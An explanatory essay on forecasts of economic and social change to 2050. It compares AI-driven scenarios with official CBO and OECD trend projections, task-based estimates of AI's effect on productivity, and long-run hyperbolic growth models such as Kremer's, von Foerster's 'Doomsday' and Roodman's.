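# How much social and technological change to expect by 2050

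## What counts as a large change, and how it is measured

Forecasts of the world in 2050 vary widely. In the most modest, the next 25 years change the world about as much as the last 25 did, with somewhat better medicine, somewhat higher incomes, and a few new devices that everybody owns. In the most dramatic, artificial intelligence (AI) takes over research and most production, and a century or more of technological progress happens within a few years. Many of these forecasts start from a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. But people who agree on when AGI will arrive often disagree about what society will look like afterwards.

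In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described a panel she had sat on in New York, whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panelists thought AGI would more likely than not arrive by 2030, but eight also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra pressed some of them on this, they switched to looser definitions of AGI. Cotra herself thinks the world in 2050 may well differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

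The numerical forecasts are just as far apart. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, whose median forecast was that the US economy would grow 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, close to the recent rate. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 75% probability that world output will double within some four-year period before the end of 2040, which would require growth of about 19% a year. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, plotted five published futures for world output per person, one of which ends in human extinction. They attribute the gap largely to whether a forecaster assumes AGI. That cannot be the whole explanation if Cotra's panelists are at all typical. The forecasts also differ partly because "change" means several different things.

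### What AI can do, how widely people use it, and how they live

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Diffusion is a technology's spread from a first working version to routine use across the economy. Both are different from a change in how people live: whether they have jobs, how they spend their days, and how long they stay healthy.

Karger and colleagues kept capability and diffusion apart in their survey. In their "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. They told respondents that this described capabilities only, and that regulation, social norms or the work of integrating new systems could delay real use. Assuming that scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist 24% of US work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, up from about 3% in 2024. So even with extremely capable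 AI available from 2030, these economists expected more than a third of working hours to go on without its help twenty years later. (The figure leaves out any work that AI has taken over completely, since nobody is then working those hours.)

Daily life can change independently of both. A new payment system can spread to every shop without changing shoppers' days much. Family life and women's employment have also changed in ways that no single invention explains. A forecast that "AI will transform the world by 2050" could therefore be true of laboratories, offices or households, and accepting it for one does not mean accepting it for the others.

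### GDP growth and compounding

The most common measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. GDP growth is the yearly percentage increase in that value, adjusted for inflation. GDP is especially useful because it puts cars, haircuts and software on one scale, and there are decades of data for comparison.

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate become large ones by mid-century. Output that grows at a rate *g* for *n* years ends up (1 + *g*)<sup>*n*</sup> times as large. For the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 this gives:

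| Growth per year | Output in 2050 (2026 = 1) | Time to double | Years of 2% growth with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 35 years | 24 |
| 2.5% | 1.8 | 28 years | 30 |
| 3.5% | 2.3 | 20 years | 42 |
| 5.3% | 3.5 | 13 years | 63 |
| 18% | about 53 | 4 years | about 200 |
| 30% | about 540 | 2.6 years | about 320 |

Rich economies have grown at roughly 2% a year for more than a century. In a survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected 2.5% growth. If AI progress were rapid, the median economist expected 3.5% in the late 2040s and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. In a 2024 model by the economist Anton Korinek, productivity (rather than total output) could grow by more than 18% a year after AGI. Researchers usually use "explosive growth" to mean growth of around 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate.

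The table holds each growth rate constant for 24 years, whereas Karger and colleagues change the rate gradually from the 2030 forecast to the 2050 one. They calculate that the US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 with rapid AI progress, compared with $43.7 trillion on the economists' overall forecast. The 25% gap is a lot of money, but it is about as much as the US economy has grown since 2016, and few people would say the world was very different then.

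The first four rows all describe a world like today's but richer. The US economy grew about 4% a year on average from 1951 to 1973. The population was also growing faster then, so 3.5% growth in the 2040s could mean a larger gain per person than in the postwar boom. No large economy has ever grown at anything like the rates in the last two rows.

### Productivity and participation

GDP can grow simply because more people work or because firms buy more machines. To isolate technology, economists use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They work it out by subtraction:

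TFP growth = output growth − *α* × capital growth − (1 − *α*) × labour growth

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose output grows 2.5%, capital 3% and labour 0.5%, with *α* at 0.4. Capital accounts for 1.2 points of growth and labour for 0.3, which leaves 1.0 for TFP, close to the recent US figure. The information technology boom of the late 1990s arguably added about 0.65 points a year, so a lasting rise of even one point would be a large change.

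Because TFP is whatever remains after the subtraction, it also includes measurement errors and anything else that affects output. It could also understate the effect of AI, because robots and data centres count as capital. If robots built more robots and output grew rapidly as a result, much of the growth would be recorded as capital accumulation, and TFP could look fairly ordinary despite the boom.

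The labour force participation rate is closer to daily life. It is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and in the United States it was 62.6% in January 2025. Economists in the same survey expected it to be 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. That number is hard to interpret on its own, because retirement, study, childcare and giving up on finding work all lower the rate too. The annual US rate was also below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that machines have replaced workers.

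The participation rate can also stay the same when people lose work, because someone who loses a job to AI and keeps applying for others remains in the labour force. This makes it risky to compare participation forecasts with claims about employment. For example, Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview on deliberately slowing AI down, describe a mid-2030s in which only 8% of Americans do paid work. Still, no choice of definition would close a gap between 8% and 55%.

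### The Technological Richter Scale

Some forecasters rank AI against earlier inventions instead of using economic statistics. In his book *On the Edge*, Nate Silver proposed a ten-point scale for this, modelled on the one for earthquakes. Each level stands for about ten times the impact of the one below, and higher levels contain fewer inventions.

The bottom half of Silver's scale runs from a passing thought in the shower (level 1) to a product that matters within its own category, such as a leading brand of windshield wipers (level 5). Level 6 covers candidates for technology of the year, from Post-it notes to the VCR. Level 7 is for the leading inventions of a decade, such as credit cards and social media, and level 8 is for those of a century, such as cars, electricity and the internet. Level 9 includes fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press, and Silver adds nuclear weapons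 with some hesitation. Level 10 marks a new epoch for the planet.

The scale is useful in surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts consider level 8 the most likely for AI by 2040. But the placements are matters of opinion, and because the scale is logarithmic, a disagreement of one level is a tenfold difference. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Silver putting blockchain at level 7, one level above the microwave oven. When he polled his readers, they ranked blockchain well below the level 6 inventions he compared it with.

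The ratings are also ambiguous about timing. Mowshowitz thinks AI already has an 8 "baked in" even without major further improvements, though he grants that its impact so far has not matched that of level 7 technologies. He is rating what AI will eventually do once people have put it to use. A forecaster asked about 2040 or 2050 has to rate what it will have done by then. For electricity or agriculture, those two ratings would have differed greatly for a long time.

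People also disagree about what should count as a 10. Silver's main example is AI taking humanity's dominant position on Earth. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* gives a 10.0 to AI that can do nearly anything people can, combined with equally able robots and much better materials and manufacturing. Humans might remain in charge of that world, so two people who give level 10 the same probability may be picturing quite different events.

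### Years of progress per year

Another group of measures, which includes "a century in a decade", expresses technological change in years of progress at some normal pace. A hundred normal years of progress in ten calendar years is a rate of ten normal years per calendar year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) takes the pace of the past century as normal. In its thought experiment, everything one would expect by 2125 at that pace happens in a single decade.

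To illustrate a century of change in a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress 1925–2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. But people, election cycles and courts do not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an equivalent picture, in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

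The rate refers to progress, which grows more slowly than research effort because discoveries get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years. They also expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

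If output kept pace with technology, a century of progress in a decade would mean ten years of 2% growth in each calendar year, or about 22% a year. That falls between the two highest rows of the growth table. The conversion is rough, since new knowledge can stay in laboratories for years before it raises output. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers about a similar threshold, progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years.

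The phrase is also ambiguous because a "year of progress" has no fixed size. Cotra describes her large-change scenario as 10,000 years of progress instead of 25, counting back to the hunter-gatherers. Progress was very slow for most of that time. She puts growth around 3000 BC at perhaps 0.1% a year, and a century at that rate produces about the same proportional growth as five years at 2%. A typical year in her 10,000 therefore represents far less progress than one in MacAskill and Moorhouse's hundred. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress, but the claim means little unless we know which years are the standard.

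Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower prediction, about biology and medicine only, in a 2024 essay also titled "Machines of Loving Grace". *Levers for Biological Progress*, from Asimov Press, quotes him as predicting that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in those fields into 5 to 10 years. He was comparing this with what human biologists would have achieved without AI. In a passage that Lockwood excerpts, Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year, even though the first is at least as fast on average. The two views are consistent if some delays, such as the length of a clinical trial, do not shrink however much intelligence is available. The average rate over a decade may then be a poor guide to progress in its first year.

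### Two hard cases

GDP measures free digital services poorly. The sale of a paper map adds to GDP, but a free map on a phone shows up mainly through the advertising that pays for it, so measured output can fall when people stop buying paper maps, even as maps improve. GDP also leaves out the value of unpaid time at home. For example, it includes the price of microwave ovens but not the value of the time they save. Mowshowitz cites a rough estimate, by the AI model Claude, that they have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time.

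Cotra observes that growth did not visibly speed up after the arrival of radio, television, computers and the internet. Many economists conclude that new technologies keep growth at 2%, and that it would have slowed without them. Another explanation is that the statistics missed some of the benefits. Growth figures alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and both may be partly right. But even if GDP missed half a percentage point of real improvement every year until 2050, true output would rise 1.8-fold instead of 1.6-fold. That difference matters for judging whether life has got moderately better or a good deal better, but it is too small to hide a 53-fold increase.

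GDP is also a total, and does not show who gains. In Korinek's model wages collapse while productivity surges, unless governments redistribute income. O'Neill and colleagues add that once people's needs are met, extra income does little for wellbeing, though other economists dispute this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Karger and colleagues' survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), some of the more bullish respondents doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant indicator in a radically changed world. They wondered whether economic activity in space would count towards it, and whether the United States would still exist.

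An informal alternative is to ask what a visitor from the past would notice. An American from 1975 who walked into a home today would recognise the refrigerator, the washing machine, the television and the car outside, but would be baffled by the phone and by a computer that answers questions in plain English. A visitor from 2000 would already know e-mail and mobile phones, and would mostly be surprised by how much people now do on their phones and by computers that can answer their questions.

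Someone who moved from 1925 to 1975 would probably have found home life more changed than someone who moved from 1975 to 2025. This intuition underlies the argument that progress has stagnated. In the Hudson Institute's summary of that argument, the internet age compares poorly with the era of electricity, indoor plumbing, antibiotics and refrigeration. The institute itself holds that the COVID pandemic and the rise of AI have largely refuted the idea that American progress was ending. Growth in the richest countries averaged about 2% a year across the whole century, so a steady growth rate can accompany very different amounts of visible change.

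A visitor's impression is also a biased measure of change. Kitchens have changed less than offices, and a tourist would not see a better cancer treatment or a more efficient warehouse. If output in 2050 were 2.3 times today's, a visitor from today might find the houses familiar and the hospitals astonishing, and their estimate of how much had changed would depend on which they entered first.

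## Projecting recent trends to 2050

The simplest forecast for 2050 assumes that growth will keep changing as slowly as it has in recent decades. Governments need forecasts like this to plan pensions and public debt, and several official bodies publish them. These forecasts give a fairly detailed picture of mid-century if the trend continues.

### Workers times productivity

A country's output equals the number of people working times the average amount each produces. Its growth rate is therefore roughly the growth of the workforce plus the growth of output per worker. If the workforce grows 0.3% a year and output per worker grows 1.4%, output grows about 1.7%. Forecasters project the workforce from births, deaths, migration and the share of each age group that works. Output per worker is harder to project, and they usually assume it will keep growing at about its recent average.

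The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes nonpartisan forecasts for Congress, breaks productivity down further. CBO (2025) describes a model that estimates potential output, the most that the economy can sustain, mainly from the labour force, the services that the capital stock provides, and TFP. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential output will grow 2.1% a year until 2030 and 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036. In the agency's longer-term projections, as summarised by the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, growth stays below 2% every year from 2027, falls to 1.5% by 2056, and averages 1.7% over the three decades. The 2025 edition projected slightly lower growth for mid-century, at 1.6% a year from 2036 to 2045 and 1.4% from 2046 to 2055, according to Fidelity's *US Debt To Explode Past World War II Highs*.

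Ageing accounts for much of the slowdown. CBO expects the US population to grow from 349 million in 2026 to only 364 million in 2056. It expects deaths to outnumber births from 2030, after which all the growth would come from immigration. Population growth would average about 0.14% a year, so output per person would grow by a little over 1.5% a year.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, projects the whole world economy with a similar method. Guillemette (2025), in *OECD global long-run economic scenarios*, uses this formula for each country:

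output = (employment × labour efficiency)<sup>0.67</sup> × capital<sup>0.33</sup>

Labour efficiency covers technology, skills and everything else that makes a worker more productive with the same equipment. If capital grows as fast as output, the growth rate of output is the sum of the growth rates of employment and labour efficiency. An average country behind the United States closes about 1.3% of the remaining gap each year. For countries at the frontier, the projection depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of global technical progress. Guillemette sets this rate at 1% a year because advanced economies have averaged about that for 30 years.

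Before 2019 the OECD assumed 1.5%. Over 24 years, the lower rate it now uses leaves labour efficiency at the frontier about 11% below what the old rate would give. The formula has no separate term for AI.

On these assumptions, growth in the world's potential output slows from about 2.9% a year now to 2.1% in the early 2040s. Growth in output per head slows from about 2% to 1¼% by 2050, and in the OECD area it averages 1½% over the whole period. The scenarios show what follows if current policies and trends continue, and Guillemette warns readers not to treat them as predictions.

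The population figures come from the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*. Its main projection, as tabulated in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), rises from 8.3 billion people in 2026 to 9 billion by 2037 and 10 billion around 2058, which implies about 9.7 billion in 2050. Yearly growth falls from 0.83% to 0.5% by 2046. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives a range of 8.9 billion to more than 10 billion for 2050.

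Recent births point towards the lower half of that range. China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). In an abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick say that humanity's fertility has probably dropped below the level needed to replace each generation. They expect world population to peak in 2056, about three decades earlier than the UN does, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). But lower fertility matters much more for 2100 than for 2050, since everyone who will be 24 or older in 2050 is already alive.

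### How uncertain the projections are

CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes and describes its projections as highly uncertain (CBO 2026). It estimates a two-thirds chance that nominal growth (growth before subtracting inflation) will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. Other forecasts can be well above CBO's central one. As the think tank AEI points out, the Trump administration expects real growth of 3.0% a year, compared with CBO's 1.8%.

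*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) surveyed experts and compared their answers with a statistical model of past growth. The median forecast was for world output per head to grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that average growth will fall between 1.0% and 3.2% a year. Over 24 years, those rates would multiply output per head by 1.3 or 2.1. The range of likely growth rates should be somewhat wider over 24 years than over 90, because good and bad decades have less time to cancel out.

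Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, used only historical data, fitting a model to output per head in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. In the model, countries share a global trend, some move together in groups, and growth can stay high or low for decades. They then used the model to simulate many possible futures. Pooling the countries gave narrower forecast ranges than treating each one separately, but the ranges for the next century were still very wide. One reason is that 118 years of data contain only about five separate 24-year periods, and the countries' histories overlap heavily.

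These ranges include stagnation and a lasting boom, but not explosive growth. Growth of 18% a year would be more than 14 standard deviations above the median in Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus's results. We can't read this literally as a probability, because a model based on 20th-century data can only show how much growth varies when people do nearly all the thinking. It can't estimate the chance that this will change.

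### The argument from steady growth

Many economists, and some AI researchers such as Andrej Karpathy, base their expectations on US income per head, which has grown at close to 2% a year for about 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. If AI is like these technologies, it will probably keep growth at that rate instead of raising it, and income per head in 2050 will be about 1.6 times what it is today.

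Projecting a past trend forward can work well. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), the economist Charles Jones imagined someone in 1929 drawing a straight line through the logarithm of US output per head since 1880 and extending it to 1987. The forecast would have missed by only about 5%, even though the forecaster knew nothing of the Depression, the Second World War or the computer.

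But the 2% average hides a slowdown. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon argues that the century after 1870 was exceptional because its main inventions could happen only once. A city can replace wells with running water, or horses with engines, but it can't repeat the gain. He estimates that US TFP has grown only about a third as fast since 1970 as it did from 1920 to 1970. He also lists "headwinds" such as ageing, rising inequality and the end of the long rise in schooling, and he projected that US output per person would grow only about 0.8% a year from 2015 to 2040. So far it has grown roughly twice that fast. Across the OECD, though, potential growth per head has slowed from around 2.2% a year in the late 1990s to 1.4%, according to its secretary-general (Cormann 2025).

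Past growth also depended on increases that can't go on forever. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, attribute more than three quarters of US growth since 1950 to people spending longer in education and a rising share of them working in research.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers times the productivity of each. US research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s without any rise in growth, so the average researcher now contributes far less to it. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as in the early 1970s. Overall, they found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, keeping growth steady until 2050 would take between three and four times today's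 research effort, from a population that is ageing and will eventually shrink.

The claim that electricity, cars and computers left growth unchanged is hard to check. If growth would have slowed without them, as many economists believe, then each of them raised it. The result also depends on the start date, because the growth rate is flat since 1870 but rises if the series begins several thousand years earlier. The sample is also small, covering a few major technologies, mostly in one country.

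AI might also differ from those technologies by doing the work of invention itself. Engines and computers made workers more productive, but people still had to do most of the inventing. An AI system that could do a researcher's job would add to the supply of researchers, which Bloom and colleagues' findings suggest is what limits growth. Their work is therefore evidence against the 2% trend continuing if AI remains a tool, but evidence for faster growth if AI becomes a substitute for scientists. The steady-growth argument is good evidence about AI that helps people with some of their work, but much weaker evidence about AGI, meaning AI that can do all of it, because no earlier technology came close to that.

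Official forecasters already expect some slowdown, projecting annual growth per head nearer 1.5% than 2%. Over 24 years, incomes would rise to 1.4 times today's level at 1.5% growth, compared with 1.6 times at 2%.

### Adding AI task by task

Economists who estimate AI's effect on growth separately usually start from a list of the tasks people do at work. They estimate how many of these tasks AI will take over or speed up and how much money this will save, then add the result to a forecast without AI. CBO adds only about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which makes output in 2036 about 1% higher than it would be without AI (Fortune, 2026). Adding AI's effect to a trend from the past 30 years risks counting it twice, because the trend already includes the gains from computers and the internet. If AI only keeps that trend going, its contribution is already part of the 2%.

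Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known calculation of this type. It uses Hulten's theorem, by which a task becoming cheaper raises TFP by approximately the task's share of the economy times the proportional saving. For example, if tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.5%. The inputs below come from Cunningham's summaries in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), except labour's share, which is the value implied by Acemoglu's total.

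1. AI could affect about 20% of US work tasks.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, so the affected share is 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each affected task. Labour makes up about 57% of the total cost, so the total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.57 = 15.4%.
4. The gain in TFP is 0.046 × 0.154 = 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

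Acemoglu considers even this estimate too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, whereas many of the remaining tasks depend heavily on context. Adjusting for this difference, he puts the ten-year gain at less than 0.53%.

The other estimates are higher, mostly because they use higher inputs. Alex Arnon (2025) of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that AI exposes about 40% of labour income to automation, roughly double Acemoglu's share of tasks. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), writing for the OECD, assume savings of 30% and add the benefit to firms whose suppliers become cheaper. They also make a deduction because industries where productivity barely improves will make up a growing share of the economy. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) use Acemoglu's formula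 with their own reading of the evidence, and separately ask what would happen if AI matched earlier waves of technology.

| Estimate | What it covers | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP over ten years | 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton | US productivity to 2035 | 0.15 points |
| OECD | US TFP over ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, by task | TFP over ten years | 0.68 points |
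| Aghion and Bunel, from past technologies | Productivity over ten years | 0.8 to 1.3 points |

Aghion and Bunel base their range on past technologies, from the US digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s at the low end to European electrification in the 1920s at the high end. Even if the high figure were added to CBO's 1.7% every year until 2050, the US economy would be twice its present size instead of 1.5 times.

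Arnon's estimate for Penn Wharton, one of the few that reach past mid-century, is that AI will raise output by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. AI's yearly contribution to growth would peak in 2032 and then fade, because automating a task raises output once but doesn't keep it growing. Arnon leaves out new products and improvements in quality, and says readers should treat the projections with considerable caution.

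Some of these inputs are out of date given what AI can do in 2026. Acemoglu's 20% came from a 2023 study of what language models could help with. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so 20% is too low a measure of AI's capabilities. The 27% saving came from experiments with people using early AI assistants, and an agent that does the whole task should save more. Arnon already expects savings to rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades.

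The 23% comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, which compared the cost of a vision system with the wages it would replace. The study did not measure language models, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply since. Arnon uses the same 23%, as does a 2025 International Monetary Fund study of Europe, so the low estimates are less independent than they look. However, the figure represents how much firms will actually automate within a decade, which depends on more than better models. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs until about 2034, so it is too early to judge its accuracy.

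If AI could affect half of all tasks, firms automated half of those, and the labour saving was 40%, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 5.7% over ten years. That is eight times the original result but still only about half a percentage point a year. With every task exposed and automated at the original 27% saving, the gain would be 15%, or about 1.4 points a year. Higher inputs can therefore raise the estimate from a negligible effect to a strong boom. But the formula can't produce explosive growth with savings of this size, because it doesn't include AI speeding up research or building more AI. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, and automating the whole economy would be a large one.

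### 2050 if trends hold

The budget figures in CBO (2026) imply a US economy of about $32 trillion in 2026, or a little over $90,000 per person. If the agency's long-run projections are right, output per person will be around $130,000 in today's money by 2050, about the same percentage gain as Americans have had since the early 2000s. In that case, every office would probably use AI, but economists would still disagree about how much it had added to growth.

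The country would be noticeably older. Most adults would still have jobs, since CBO expects the labor force participation rate to slip only from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036. Ageing would push it down gradually after that. Social Security and Medicare would take a larger share of national income than they do now. According to the Peterson Foundation's summary, interest on the federal debt would overtake Social Security in 2047 and cost more than either program by 2050.

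Poorer countries would change more, and a family in India would probably notice more change by 2050 than a family in Ohio. In Guillemette's baseline, output per head in the large emerging economies grows 2.6% a year and nearly doubles by 2050. India grows fastest among the major economies, partly because many more Indian women take paid work. China still has the world's largest economy at purchasing power parity, though it adds less and less to global growth. The typical OECD country moves from 66% of the US standard of living to 73%. Carbon-based fuels still supply three quarters of the world's energy.

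## The case from long-run history for faster growth

The previous section described steady 2% growth in US income per head since the 19th century. Over the past 10,000 years, though, growth in world output has sped up. The earliest doublings probably took thousands of years, whereas world output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* charts the same data over two periods. In the chart that starts in 1950, the line is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale and seems natural to extend. When the chart starts in 5000 BC, the line bends upwards until it is almost vertical, and it is much less obvious what comes next. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) lists the choice of time frame among the non-technical assumptions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who doubt it. Economists mostly rely on the recent record. According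 to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, a survey found that leading growth economists overwhelmingly expect the world economy to grow by around 2% a year over the coming century.

The two records also measure different things. Total output rises when the population grows or when each person earns more, and until about 1800 nearly all of its growth came from population. Which record is the better guide to 2050 depends on why growth sped up and whether that cause still operates.

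### More people, more ideas

The standard explanation comes from the economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Inventing something costs the same however many people go on to use it. A larger population contains more potential inventors, so technology improves faster for everyone. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and the extra food supported more people. Those people then had more ideas. In its simplest form the model has two equations:

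growth rate of technology = *g* × population

growth rate of population = growth rate of technology ÷ (1 − *α*)

Here *g* is the average person's research productivity, and 1 − *α* is land's share of output, which Kremer puts at about a third at most. If the share is a third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Together, the equations give a population growth rate proportional to population size.

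The estimates roughly match this. World population grew about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, 0.07% a year from then until 1600, and 2% a year in the 1960s. In Kremer's main regression, growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries before the industrial era and found support for the claim that technology produced more people, not richer ones.

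Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmanians lacked even the Australians' spear-throwers, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that this ranking had a 1 in 120 chance if population made no difference. But there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. Kremer's model, when fitted to the Old World, also predicts only about a sixth of the Americas' actual population density.

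### Why the curve reaches infinity

Growth is exponential when the growth rate stays the same, and hyperbolic when the growth rate rises with the size of whatever is growing. The general equation is:

growth rate = *s* × *y*<sup>*B*</sup>

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy, and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, as in Kremer's simple model, every doubling in size doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long.

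The blogger Scott Alexander gives a simplified example in his 2019 essay *1960*. The world's population starts at 100 million in AD 1 and doubles after 1,000 years, then after another 500, 250 and 125, reaching 1.6 billion in 1875. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds 2,000 years, so population would double infinitely many times by about the year 2000. This can't happen under exponential growth, because every doubling takes the same amount of time.

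A smaller *B* delays the date but does not remove it. When *B* is 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. An economy that doubled in 20 years would double again in about 14 and then in about 9, and its output would become infinite about 63 years after the start.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind was partly a joke. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their formula was:

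population = 179 billion ÷ (years left)<sup>0.99</sup>

The years left reach zero in late 2026, give or take 5.5 years. From that range they picked Friday 13 November, which was Heinz von Foerster's birthday, according to the alumni profile in UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020). The typical error over two millennia was about 7%. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years using the population figures of his time.

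In 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and is now 0.83%. The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before the population did. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still slightly above the prediction in 1994. For 2020 the formula gave about 27 billion people, more than three times the actual figure.

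The pattern ended when fertility fell. Population can grow only so fast, and once technology was improving faster than that, incomes began to rise. When people were poor, extra income had led to more surviving children, but as incomes rose further, parents had fewer. Kremer lists several likely reasons, including longer education and the higher wages that parents, especially mothers, give up to raise a child. Extra output then raised incomes instead of population. If his regression still held, today's population would be growing by more than 4% a year.

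Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that governments would need to bring family size down to just over two children. In most of the world it has since fallen to that level or lower, largely through parents' own choices. The curve fitted 2,000 years of data but failed within about 40 years, because a close fit to the past could not show whether people would keep having more children as output grew.

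### Roodman's model and the year 2047

World output has stayed closer to its long-run curve than population has, because incomes kept rising after fertility fell. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model includes random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, so it can produce alternative histories. In one simulated history the economy explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson writes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

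Output cannot become infinite, so the equation must stop describing the economy by that date. On the fitted curve, output grows roughly 60-fold in the first 11 months of 2046, but nobody could build factories or power stations that quickly. In the equation, every new idea also spreads round the world instantly. Roodman notes that with realistic delays, output could become enormous but would stay finite. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated boom turned into a collapse. He reads the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable.

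The range of 16 years either way is also too narrow. It covers random shocks and imprecise estimates, but leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman's tests suggest that the model is at least incomplete. Growth in the 19th century was much faster than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it would have predicted.

The gap has probably widened since. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates *B* at 0.55. Ignoring the random shocks, a curve with that value that reaches infinity in 2047 would have the world economy growing by nearly 9% a year in 2026, about three times the actual rate. If output has grown 3% a year since 2019, the time left until the curve reaches infinity has shrunk by only about three years over those seven years, which moves the date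 from 2047 to around 2051.

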